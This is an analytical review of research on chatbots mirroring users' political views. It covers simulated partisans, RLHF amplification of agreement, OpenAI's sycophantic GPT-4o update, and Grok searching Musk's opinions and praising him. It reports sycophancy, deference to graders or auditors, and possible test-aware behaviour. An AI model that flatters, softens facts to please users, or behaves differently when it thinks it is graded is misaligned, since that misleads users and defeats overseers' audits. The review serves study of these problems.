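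Finally, the researchers asked the chatbots a fixed set of factual questions at the end of each session, with the conversation still in the input. One question was whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election. ChatGPT gave an explicit "no" to the right-wing populist in about 60–70% of replies, against more than 85% for the centrist and the two liberals. Grok's rate fell from about 75% for the liberals to 65% for the right-wing populist. The remaining replies typically acknowledged "concerns" or "allegations" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence, so the chatbots mostly softened the fact without changing it. Their answers about the cause of global warming and whether vaccines do more harm than good barely changed. Numerical confidence ratings also varied with the user's politics, including on the security of the 2020 election.

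### Extreme users, speed and calls to action

Bisbee and colleagues conclude that this behaviour, which they call pandering, is strongest with ideologically extreme users. Their clearest support comes from a separate score for whether the chatbot encouraged the user to act on their views. It did so, explicitly or implicitly, in at least 95% of conversations with each of the two extreme characters, in every tone, and in 66% to 90% of conversations with the centrist, depending on tone. A label that fits two-thirds of conversations with a centrist must cover some fairly mild encouragement, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the percentages themselves. Calls to action were even more common in Grok's conversations.

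The right-wing populist's messages had the lowest average similarity to the chatbot's replies, although the gap closed fastest for this character. Fu and colleagues found that the most right-wing label sometimes produced a weaker shift than a milder one. Both results are reasons not to expect a simple rule.

Most of the similarity was there from the start. It rose by 0.0016 per turn, or 0.016 over ten turns, while the averages for different characters and tones lay between 0.70 and 0.79. A chatbot also carried a little over from one topic to the next. The order of topics was random, and the opening exchange on a topic was about 0.01 more similar for each topic the pair had already discussed.

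### How far persuasion and the stopping rule explain the agreement

The simulated user's instructions included the line "you want to convince the other person to adopt your perspective", and the simulated user also decided when it had succeeded. Both features could produce high rates of agreement even in a model that doesn't mirror anyone.

Several rounds of argument may change a chatbot's answers through persuasion rather than mirroring, and the experiment can't separate the two because it has no condition in which the same arguments come from a third party. Many of the positions were also easy to accept. The right-wing populist argued that individuals have a right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal argued that medical professionals should determine vaccine safety. A chatbot can agree with both without contradicting itself. Agreement counts as mirroring only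 if it exceeds the agreement the chatbot would have shown a user with no visible politics, and these conversations include no such user. When ChatGPT agreed with a liberal that American elections are secure, it may only have been giving its usual answer.

The stopping rule makes this worse, because it gives the chatbot many chances to agree and ends the conversation the first time it seems to. Suppose any single reply has a 15% chance of sounding like agreement, whatever the user's politics. If the user never gives up, the chance of at least one such reply in ten turns is 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 80%, which is well inside the reported range even without any mirroring. The 15% is invented for illustration, and the simulated users sometimes gave up, but a polite "you raise a fair point" could easily have ended some of the chats.

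Bisbee and colleagues checked whether the simulated users had given way, which would also look like convergence. GPT-4o reviewed the conversations and classified the users as having held their position in more than 85% of them under most conditions. Users almost never abandoned their position completely. This addresses the concern about the users, but not whether the chatbot had really agreed when the codeword appeared.

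They also argue that changes in the users' own views can't explain the result, because confrontational users hardly ever changed their views and, according to the text, drew the strongest pandering. But agreement rates were lower for confrontational users, ranging from 50% to 89% depending on political identity, than for sympathetic ones, whose rates ranged from 68% to 98%. At least by this measure, which produced the headline figure, being stubborn and rude seems to have made a chatbot less likely to agree.

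The 60–90% figure therefore best measures how often a persistent advocate comes away satisfied. It is an upper limit on mirroring, and the true rate may be well below it. Bisbee and colleagues also expect their results to overstate the effect in ordinary use, because their simulated users express their politics more clearly than most people do. The question about illegal voting is better evidence because its wording never changed and the codeword did not affect how the researchers scored it, although it was also asked after the user had argued a case.

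In Timoneda's experiment, which had no persuasion or stopping rule, newer systems still mirrored their users on abortion, though much less uniformly. Gemma refused to take a position with anyone, and Claude refused with almost everyone.

### Conversations with real people

Bisbee and colleagues looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a public collection of conversations between real people and older versions of ChatGPT. They listed 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker", and scored the user's side and the chatbot's side of each conversation from −1 (only liberal terms) to +1 (only conservative terms). They left out conversations in which the user asked for a particular political perspective. In the 7,674 political conversations that remained, a one-point difference in the user's score was associated with a 0.32-point difference in the chatbot's.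 When they compared different conversations by the same person, the figure was 0.42.

Chatbots clearly repeat some of real users' vocabulary back to them. It is harder to tell whether they also repeat users' opinions, because a chatbot may use the same term only to match the user's register. Some of the paired terms also refer to different things. "Voter fraud" and "voter suppression", for example, are different complaints about elections, and a chatbot that answers a question about fraud has to use the word. Most of the conversations were also too short to show mirroring building up. Jain and colleagues report that WildChat interactions average 2.5 turns.

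To get longer histories, Jain and colleagues recruited 38 American students and asked them to use a study chatbot for two weeks in place of their usual one. The chatbot ran GPT-4.1 Mini in one continuous conversation. Participants sent an average of 90 messages on topics such as coursework, travel, health and cooking, and nobody told them to discuss politics. The researchers then gave these histories to several models and measured two kinds of sycophancy separately.

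Agreement sycophancy is flattering or excessive approval of the user. The test used ten personal conflicts adapted from a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. A reply counted as sycophantic if it didn't suggest the user had done anything wrong. The researchers compared replies generated without conversation history to replies generated with the full history, a memory profile condensed from it, or an equally long set of unrelated chats.

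| Model | Full history | Memory profile |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +2 | +33 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | no significant change | no significant change |

The numbers are estimated changes in percentage points. For three of the five models, a short profile increased approval far more than the conversations it was drawn from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suspect that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Unrelated chats also increased approval, by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Since those chats contained nothing about the user, some of the apparent response to the user is a response to a long input.

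Perspective sycophancy is closer to political mirroring. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini each explained one policy that the US government could adopt on topics such as immigration, taxes and abortion. Participants saw one explanation written with their history and one written without it, in random order, and rated from 1 to 4 how closely each reflected their political views.

On average, the history made no significant difference to how closely the models' explanations matched the participant's views, but it mattered whether the model had worked out the participant's politics. The researchers asked each model to describe the participant's views, then had the participant rate the description. GPT-4.1 Mini's description was at least somewhat accurate for 71% of participants and Claude's for 45%, and the models often declined to guess. When the history had given a model a very accurate picture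 of the participant's views, its explanations scored about a quarter to half a point closer to those views than when the history had revealed nothing.

That effect is modest and may be even smaller, because the regression has no separate term for how well a model understood a participant when it wrote without the history. If participants whose politics were easy to guess also tended to like the model's standard explanations, some of that preference will show up as mirroring. Participants also rated the two explanations differently in 48% of pairs, so a history often changed the answer without bringing it closer to the user.

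The simulated partisans in *AI Pandering*, who argue about elections, reveal much more about their politics to a chatbot than students who ask about statistics and recipes. In ordinary use, mirroring probably depends on whether politics comes up.

### Whether chatbots pull their users toward the centre

In 2026 John Burn-Murdoch, a data journalist at the Financial Times, published an analysis that seems to contradict these findings. According to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya, simulated users discussed 61 topics from a large American election survey with each of the main chatbots. Half of the users had no political background, and half had one based on real Americans' views. Grok nudged users toward the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek nudged them toward the centre-left. All of the chatbots moved users with extreme views toward more moderate ones, even when the chatbot had information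 about the user's politics.

The result depends heavily on how the analysis calculated a nudge. According to a critique in UnHerd, Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average:

view after the chat = 0.8 × starting view + 0.2 × chatbot's answer

With this formula, a user becomes more moderate whenever the chatbot's answer is more moderate than the user. A mirroring chatbot can easily give such an answer. Suppose a chatbot's normal answer has a stance score of −1, slightly left of centre, and the chatbot shifts its answer 60% of the way from there toward the user's stance.

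| User | Starting view | Chatbot's answer | View after the chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far left | −9 | −5.8 | −8.4 |
| Far right | +9 | +5.0 | +8.2 |

The two users get answers almost 11 points apart, which is strong mirroring, but under the formula both still move toward the centre. Without mirroring, they would have ended at −7.4 and +7.0. Mirroring therefore reduces the nudge by 60% without changing its direction. The nudge disappears only if the chatbot fully adopts the user's position.

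Both findings can be true because one compares a chatbot's answers to different users, while the other compares each answer with the views of the user who received it. In Timoneda's experiment, GPT-5.5's answers on abortion fit both findings. They averaged 6.79 for users who had revealed nothing and 4.82 for strongly conservative users, which was about two points closer to the conservative users' views but still near the middle of the scale. The 4.82 average combines liberal, neutral and conservative answers.

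The moderating effect isn't universal, though. When DeepSeek and Grok took a position on abortion with strongly conservative users, their answers averaged 0.09 and 0.07 on the scale from 0 (a total ban) to 10, which is too close to the extreme to moderate anyone's view. Both systems usually declined to take a position, so these averages rest on a minority of conversations.

UnHerd also accuses the analysis of ignoring sycophancy, which seems inconsistent with Hvylya's account of simulated users whose politics the chatbot knew. Its objection to the 20% weight is much stronger. The weight apparently came from research on chatbots instructed to persuade people, and nothing suggests that an ordinary conversation moves someone a fifth of the way toward a chatbot's answer. In the field experiment reported in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a chatbot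 argued against users' views on universal basic income whenever it could, but shifted their attitudes by only 0.034 standard deviations.

The Financial Times analysis is thus better evidence of where chatbots' answers fall on the political spectrum than of how they affect readers. It also looks at each conversation in isolation. A right-wing populist who gets a fairly moderate answer about election fraud, along with a list of right-wing outlets to read, may not end up any closer to the centre.

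## How training on approval produces mirroring, and how that differs from pleasing the rater

Developers train a chatbot in two stages. They first train a model to predict text in a very large collection of writing, then adjust it using scores for its answers. Either stage can teach the model to mirror its user's views.

### Continuing in the voice of the conversation

In the first stage of training, the model sees the beginning of a text and learns to make the words that came next more probable. It predicts better if it uses clues about who is writing. Replies to a forum post complaining about illegal immigrants, for example, probably agree with it more often than the general public would, because people often discuss politics with others who share their views. If people later use the model as a chatbot, a conservative's message resembles the opening of a conversation among conservatives,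 so agreement is a likely continuation.

Perez and colleagues gave a similar explanation in 2022, after finding about as much sycophancy in models that had only learned to predict text as in models with further training. The explanation doesn't hold for every model, though. On a few hundred of the same questions, two of OpenAI's fine-tuned models from that period agreed strongly with users, while its purely predictive models showed no tendency to agree.

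More recently, *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small models on multiple-choice questions from 57 academic subjects. When the user claimed to believe a wrong answer, the models chose it 63.7% of the time on average. Three of the seven, Falcon 7B, OPT 6.7B and Pythia 6.9B, were trained only to predict text, and even the lowest rate among the seven was 46.6%, well above the 25% that guessing would produce. But small models of this kind can answer few such questions correctly, so these three may only have repeated a letter that had just appeared in the text.

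### How training enlarges a slight preference

In the second stage, raters compare two answers to the same message and pick the better one. A separate program, the reward model, learns from these choices to score any answer. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This process is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse what this does to agreement. Reward models commonly use this formula:

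chance that raters prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B))

Suppose that raters have no preference about immigration policy, but pick the answer that agrees with the user in 55% of comparisons. To match their choices, the reward model has to score agreeing answers higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. In an idealised version of the training step, each answer's probability then changes as follows:

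new probability ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how hard the training pushes toward high scores, as opposed to keeping the model close to where it started. If the model initially recommended lower immigration in half of its answers to everyone, the results would be:

| Training strength (β) | Recommends cuts to a conservative | Recommends cuts to a progressive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
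| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 5 | 73% | 27% |
| 10 | 88% | 12% |

The 55% figure is invented, but any slight preference would grow in the same way. At β = 1 the model reproduces the raters' preference, and stronger training exaggerates it. The two users can end up with opposite advice even if no rater favours either policy.

Training of this kind has little effect on answers the model almost never gives. If it agreed with a user's claim once in 1,000 answers, the same reward at β = 10 would raise that to about seven in 1,000. This may be one reason the models in Timoneda's experiment shifted on abortion but not on Nazism, although their developers may also have trained them on Nazism specifically.

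The direction of the effect depends on how strong the raters' preferences are as well as how common they are. If 55% of raters prefer agreement in nine comparisons out of ten, but only 5% prefer it in the tenth, the average difference in reward favours correcting the user.

Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available reward models on factual questions where the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question they generated 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of questions. Picking the best-scoring answer from a larger set of candidates made sycophancy more common on those questions and rarer on the others. A question about how many immigrants to admit has no correct answer, so a preference for accuracy does less to offset a preference for agreement.

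### What raters actually prefer

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons raters might favour agreement. Agreeing with someone can seem supportive or polite, even to a rater who doesn't share the opinion. Raters may also prefer answers that match their own beliefs, and the effect of that depends on whose questions they're rating. If progressives rate answers to other people's questions and favour progressive answers, the reward pushes the answers every user gets to the left, which produces a political lean rather than mirroring. If users rate answers to their own questions, the reward favours answers that match each user's beliefs, and the model learns to mirror them. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that the second arrangement produces more sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

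*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) provided early evidence about what raters prefer. The study used 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to train assistants. GPT-4 labelled the answers for 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and whether they matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected an answer's chance of being preferred. No feature changed that chance by more than about six percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the most predictive features, although raters also rewarded truthfulness.

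Sharma and colleagues tested the reward model for Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions, each paired with an answer that endorsed it and answers that corrected it. The model scored the endorsement above a bare correction 95% of the time. This comparison favored the endorsements, because each was the best of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections offered no explanation. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time.

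During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased, including giving warmer feedback on texts that the user liked. Sycophancy was already present when that training began, so Sharma and colleagues concluded that the earlier stages had probably contributed. They noted that if the reward model had strongly penalised sycophancy, training should have removed it.

A larger analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker and more justified than the simple story implies. The study examined three collections of human ratings and separated claims that deserved agreement from claims that didn't. It took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

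| Source of the ratings | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's crowd workers | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, where the public votes | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment, with annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The numbers are percentage points. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model trained on such data can still learn a broader link between agreement and reward, but they didn't train any models on these ratings to test this. Chatbot Arena's voters rate answers to their own prompts, so its large figure for invalid moral claims fits the conjecture about self-rating. But the collections differ in many other ways, and Anthropic's crowd workers showed the strongest preference for agreement overall.

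### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

ChatGPT's users also rate answers to their own questions by clicking a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company added these clicks as a reward signal in an update to GPT-4o, which it finished releasing on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

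OpenAI used several reward signals at once. Its early assessment was that the update's changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The update also included changes to memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, so the clicks were probably one cause among several.

OpenAI's checks before release relied partly on the same kind of approval. It gave the new model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy and released the update because of the users' reactions. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday 27 April as a stopgap, then began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

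The old system prompt had told the model to "match the user's vibe", and many people blamed that line. The programmer Simon Willison, who had published the two prompts side by side, later added that OpenAI had ruled it out as the cause. Other observers said the line was much older than the update. (A comparable instruction to copy users' tone comes up again in Grok's case.)

In its account, OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-4o's political answers changed. The company trained on users' approval and got a model that validated users too much, but the link to political mirroring is an inference.

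### Where an opinion takes effect inside a model

A model processes text in layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers for every token. Researchers can read these numbers partway through and estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there.

Wang and colleagues measured how Llama 3.1 8B's preference between answers changed across its 32 layers. Without a user's opinion, the model developed a preference for the correct answer in the later layers. When the user stated a wrong opinion, the model's preferences began to diverge from that pattern around layer 16, and by about layer 19 it favored the user's answer. They describe this as the opinion overriding what the model had learned, but their measurements suggest that a strong preference for the correct answer never formed when the opinion was present, so there was little to override.

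Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models* that, in the same model, the user's opinion starts to matter earlier than this method can detect. They selected questions that the model answered correctly unless the user suggested a wrong answer. Then they copied its internal numbers from the run without an opinion into the run with one, a layer at a time, to see where this restored the correct answer. The copying began to have an effect around layer 12, but the model didn't select its answer until layer 17, so the opinion was already in place by then and influenced the selection.

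Much of this influence passed through a few attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of the text to another. Disabling some of them removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced the model's accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In models from Mistral and Google, the influence was spread over more heads. A different set of heads was responsible when the model gave in to users who only asked "Are you sure?" without suggesting an answer. Giving in to pressure and adopting a stated opinion may therefore need separate remedies.

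Agreement and praise also seem to be separate. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) compared a model's internal activations when it agreed with a false claim, agreed with a true one, and praised the user. For each behaviour, they calculated a direction, the average difference in activations between cases with and without it. The cosine similarity between the directions for true and false agreement fell from about 0.99 in the early layers, where they were almost identical, to about 0.07 by layer 25. The direction for praise was different from both throughout.

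Adding one of these directions to the model's internal numbers changed the corresponding behaviour and left the other two almost unchanged. So a developer who trains a model to stop flattering people, as OpenAI had to after its update, can't assume it will also stop agreeing with them.

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by apparent motive instead. They instructed a model to act out warmth, approval-seeking or avoidance of conflict in 948 situations. A language model that read only the replies identified the type correctly 58% of the time, but the types could be separated perfectly using the first model's internal activations from layer 14 onward. This is less surprising given that each type had its own instructions, which the model had just processed. When the pressure came from the situation alone, without such instructions, the types could still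 be distinguished with 97% accuracy, but the wording of those situations also differed between types.

Most of these experiments used questions with a known correct answer. It is unclear whether models mirror a user's opinion on immigration through the same process, because there is no correct answer for that opinion to replace. None of the experiments compared mirroring a user with pleasing a grader.

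### The rater as a cause of mirroring

If raters reward agreement, a model could learn to agree with whoever is speaking or to satisfy whoever is grading. Both rules earn the same reward in training as long as the raters like answers that agree with the user. When users rate their own chats, the speaker and the grader are the same person, so training gives the model no reason to learn one rule over the other.

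Agreeing with the user and satisfying the grader lead to different answers only when the user and the grader want different things. Suppose a conservative user asks about immigration, and the input mentions that a progressive institute will score the reply. A model that agrees with the user recommends cutting immigration, while a model that satisfies the grader argues against cuts. Without the mention of the institute, the first model still recommends cuts, but the second model's answer depends on who it infers is grading. If it infers that the user is grading, it also recommends cuts, and its reply looks like mirroring. If the input is laid out like an academic survey, it gives the answer an academic would supposedly want.

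An experiment by Bhattacharjee and colleagues comes close to showing that a rater can make a model agree with its users rather than with the rater. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge as the rater. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, another model wrote two sets of scoring rules, one emphasising the value and the other its opposite. The instructions for writing the rules never mentioned sycophancy, but some of the rules rewarded it anyway. The rules emphasising social harmony favoured answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

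After 1,000 training steps, models trained to show these values wrongly agreed with users in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for models trained to show the opposite values. The gap grew steadily from 0.3 points at step 10. The test messages came from many simulated users with different beliefs, and the scoring rules weren't in the input. The models had learned a habit from the judge and then applied it to whoever was speaking. The effect is small, however, and the researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to produce it. Among twenty randomly chosen values, some increased wrongful agreement and others reduced it.

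The effect of phrasing also suggests that models respond to the speaker. Wang and colleagues found that "I believe the right answer is B" consistently produced more agreement than the same claim attributed to other people. Atwell and colleagues proposed a similar comparison with a stranger. Claiming to be a beginner or a professor changed agreement by no more than 4.4 points in any model. If the models were treating the opinion as evidence, a professor's opinion should have counted for more. But a model that took the user for its grader could also produce these results.

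Pleasing the rater demands more of a model than mirroring does, because the model has to detect from its input that someone is grading and infer what they want. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, argued in 2023 that more capable models are better at recognising the circumstances in which they are trained, and are therefore more likely to learn behaviour that appears only in those circumstances (quoted by Willison). If so, deference to raters could become more common as models improve, and tests that a model can recognise as tests would be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary users.

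### An audit that may have measured deference to the auditor

The Törnberg and Schimmel study is the most direct attempt to find out whether models adjust their political answers to an imagined examiner. Törnberg and Schimmel collected 30,990 responses in April 2026 from six models: GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from the Political Compass Test, a Pew quiz that sorts voters into types, and Pew opinion surveys. They knew how real Democrats and Republicans had answered the survey questions, so they could calculate which group a model's answers were closer to.

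They then took the 500 survey questions that divided the parties most and put one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question". The table gives the share of questions on which a model's answers were closer to Democrats' answers.

| Person asking | Range across the six models |
|---|---|
| Not described | 70–77% |
| University researcher auditing AI | within 5 points of the above |
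| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative sentence moved the models 28 to 62 points to the right, and all six ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. The progressive sentence moved them only 10 to 17 points to the left. The paper's headline ratio of 8 to 1 comes from a measure of how far one set of answers would have to shift to match another, on which the rightward movement averaged 0.081 and the leftward movement 0.010.

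Törnberg and Schimmel attribute this asymmetry to what the models assume about a person who isn't described. The models expected that person to want the Democrats' preferred option in 75% of cases, but expected the conservative to want it in only 19%. If the models already take the unnamed person for a left-leaning academic, a user's claim to be progressive adds little information, while a claim to be conservative contradicts the assumption. Part of the left-wing bias that audits report would then come from the models deferring to the auditor.

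### How well that explanation holds up

The 8 to 1 ratio is unstable because the leftward shift is so close to zero. When the researchers put the questions to the models three more times and averaged all four runs, the leftward shift disappeared (0.000), leaving no meaningful ratio. The models also had little room to move left, so a change from 74% to 89% is bigger than it looks. On a log-odds scale, which accounts for this, the midpoints of the ranges in the table give a rightward shift a little under twice the leftward one. The asymmetry appears in every model, but its size depends heavily on the measure used.

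The lack of a clear reaction to the university researcher fits this explanation, but also fits a fixed left-leaning default. A model could give left-leaning answers when the prompt doesn't indicate the user's politics, and still mirror a user who claims to be conservative.

In a smaller but more informative test, Törnberg and Schimmel used the 30 most partisan questions and replaced the undescribed person with an ordinary American answering a survey, a student doing civics homework or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. If the models lean left mainly to suit an academic, their answers should have moved well to the right. They moved right by only 0.035 for the ordinary American and 0.032 for the retiree, and left by 0.008 for the student, compared with a shift of 0.469 to the right for the conservative Republican. GPT-5 accounts for more than two-thirds of the average shift for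 the ordinary American, while DeepSeek-R1 moved slightly left. Two of the descriptions still mention a survey, so the models may have imagined a pollster. Even so, most of the lean doesn't seem to depend on an academic asking.

The models' statements about the unnamed person are also ambiguous. On a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), the models placed this person's politics at 3.9 on average, which is close to the midpoint of 4, not clearly progressive. The models may have picked the Democratic option as the one the person wanted because they would have given that answer anyway.

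Törnberg and Schimmel rely heavily on the finding that models that leaned further left at the start moved further right for the conservative (r = 0.80). They argue that a model with firm left-wing views should have resisted more, so the pattern points to accommodation. But the shift is the final position minus the starting one, so the starting position appears in both quantities and would produce a positive correlation even if the starting and final positions were unrelated.

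The paper's scores for each model on the 30 most partisan questions can be used to estimate the size of this problem. The correlation on those questions is 0.83. If the starting and final positions were unrelated but varied as much as they do in the data, the shared starting position alone would produce a correlation of about 0.57.

Comparing how far left a model started with how far right it finished avoids the problem, because the two measures share no term. Their correlation is 0.55, but six models are too few to distinguish that from zero, and it falls to 0.18 without GPT-5. The correlation therefore adds little to the case for accommodation.

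This also weakens Törnberg and Schimmel's answer to another objection. "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" can be read as a request to answer like a conservative Republican, so some of the swing may be the model following an instruction. They accept that this probably contributes, but argue, partly from the same correlation, that it can't explain the whole swing.

The large swing is good evidence that these models follow a declared conservative, whether by agreeing with the user or by playing a conservative role. The evidence that they defer to a grader is much weaker. In the experiment, some examiners introduced themselves as researchers at the progressive Center for American Progress or the conservative Heritage Foundation. The answers shifted in the expected directions, but less than they did for the declared partisans, and again further to the right than to the left. But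 these researchers were also asking the questions, so a model that agrees with the speaker would have shifted too.

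## Deference to the operator

An operator rarely speaks in the conversation, but its views can still shape the model's answer. Most directly, it can put an instruction in the system prompt. A refugee charity, for example, could instruct the model to argue for admitting more people. The charity could also assign the model a persona, such as a veteran asylum lawyer, and let it infer what such a person would recommend. A company that trains its own model can build in a slant through the texts and scoring rules it chooses. A model may also favor its owner's views without anyone asking it to, if it infers who built it and what that person thinks.

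Training choices are the hardest of these to trace from outside. In June 2025 Elon Musk, who owns xAI, asked users of X for "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true" statements to train Grok on. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that the replies included claims that Michelle Obama is a man and that Covid vaccines had caused millions of unexplained deaths. It is unclear how much of this material xAI used.

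### One slant for every user

Operator deference gives every user the same slant, while mirroring gives each user a different one. Suppose a model's usual answer on immigration has a stance score of −1, and an operator that wants lower immigration deploys it. These invented scores show what each kind of deference would do:

| | Progressive user | Conservative user | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
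| No deference | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Operator deference | +5 | +5 | +5 | 0 |
| Mirroring | −5 | +3 | −1 | 8 |
| Both | +1 | +9 | +5 | 8 |

Deference to the operator shifts a model's average score across users, while mirroring makes its scores differ from user to user. The two can occur together, as in Fu and colleagues' test of assigned personas. The average alone is weak evidence of deference, because a model that scores +5 with everybody may simply lean right.

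In May 2025, Grok began answering questions about baseball, animals and taxes with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. One user asked whether a pitcher's reported pay was accurate, and the reply didn't mention baseball. This was an extreme case of uniformity, since neither the asker's politics nor the question made much difference to the answer. According to Czopek, xAI said that someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. If xAI's account is right, the company hadn't approved the instruction, but the model couldn't distinguish it from an approved one because it appeared in the operator's part of the input.

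### The instruction that protected Musk

In February 2025, users asked Grok who was the biggest spreader of misinformation on X, and its displayed reasoning mentioned an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". A model's description of its own instructions can be wrong, but Igor Babuschkin, an engineer at xAI, confirmed that this one had been added. He blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI and "hasn't fully absorbed xAI's culture yet". He also said that Musk had not been involved and that the company had reversed the change once users pointed it out.

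The evidence that this was an instruction is very strong. The instruction removed some of the evidence and left Grok to reach a conclusion from the rest, so an answer could look like an honest summary of the sources. Babuschkin said the employee made the change because they "thought it would help". On that account, the employee rather than the model guessed what the company would like.

### Grok 4 looks up its owner's opinions

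xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025. Two days later, Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked it which side it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, and demanded a one-word answer. The reasoning that Grok displayed shows a web search for Musk's stance, then a search of X for posts by Musk that mentioned Israel, Palestine, Gaza or Hamas. The searches returned ten web pages and 19 posts. Grok answered "Israel".

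Other people got similar results. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, found that 54 of the 64 citations in one answer about the conflict concerned Musk, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch also saw Grok search for Musk's views on American immigration policy. Grok didn't search for his views when asked for the best type of mango.

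Willison found no instruction that would explain this behavior. Grok readily repeated its system prompt, which told it to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and didn't mention Musk's opinions. Willison guessed that Grok "knows" xAI built it and Musk owns xAI, and so looks for Musk's views when someone asks for its opinion. Grok's response to a slightly reworded question supports this guess. When Willison asked who "one" should support instead of who Grok supported, it ran five searches and wrote a long comparison of the arguments on each side, ignoring his request for a one-word answer.

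On 15 July xAI gave much the same explanation. It wrote that when the model is asked what it thinks, it reasons that an AI has no opinion, but since it is Grok 4 by xAI, it searches for what xAI or Musk has said "to align itself with the company". Grok was therefore inferring that it should follow the company's views, but it is less certain where this habit came from. According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI had promised "a fix to the underlying model" in a comment added to the prompt two days earlier, which suggests that the company thought the problem lay partly in the trained model. Training may have rewarded agreement with Musk, or Grok may have learned only that a company's product speaks for the company and inferred from this that it should look up Musk's views.

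Grok's search for Musk's posts is unusually direct evidence because it is something the model did, not just something it said about itself. However, the search doesn't establish how much the posts influenced the final answer. Another user who asked the same question saw Grok search for its own earlier statements instead and answer "Palestine". Operator deference predicts the same slant for every user only on average. Two people can get opposite answers by chance, or because one wrote "you" and the other wrote "one", so a fair comparison needs the same wording and many repetitions.

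xAI's remedy was an instruction against the inference. The new line in the system prompt said that answers "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok.

### The praise of November 2025

Four months later, X users noticed that Grok praised Musk to an absurd degree. Asked to pick between Musk and the quarterbacks Peyton Manning and Ryan Leaf in an American football draft, it chose "Elon Musk, without hesitation". It also predicted that Musk would beat Mike Tyson in a fight, and wrote that it would sooner wipe out Slovakia than disable Musk's brain, according to The Daily Dot's *Second-hand embarrassment*. Musk replied that Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting".

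Leading prompts probably account for some of this. Someone who asks a model to choose between Slovakia and Musk's brain wants a quotable answer, and people competing for the silliest reply had little reason to post the sensible ones. But a question that offers two professional quarterbacks does little to push a model toward Musk. Mirroring doesn't explain this well either, since many of the askers seem to have wanted to mock Musk, and a model that mirrored their views would have mocked him too.

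The most useful evidence comes from a weak source, a post on the blog Rude Vulture titled *Elon Musk's mention radically impacts Grok's answers*. One user asked Grok whether Bill Gates was right that Rome fell mainly because its population collapsed. Grok said no, and that Gates had "oversimplified the issue". When another user attributed the same claim to Musk, Grok said yes, and that Musk was "pointing to a real and important factor". Despite their opposite verdicts, the two replies drew on similar history, including the Antonine Plague, and both accepted that population decline had contributed.

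This is a single pair of answers, and Grok's answers vary between runs. Anyone could easily repeat the question fifty times with each name and fifty times with no name. If the difference persisted, adversarial prompting couldn't explain it, because neither question includes a request for praise.

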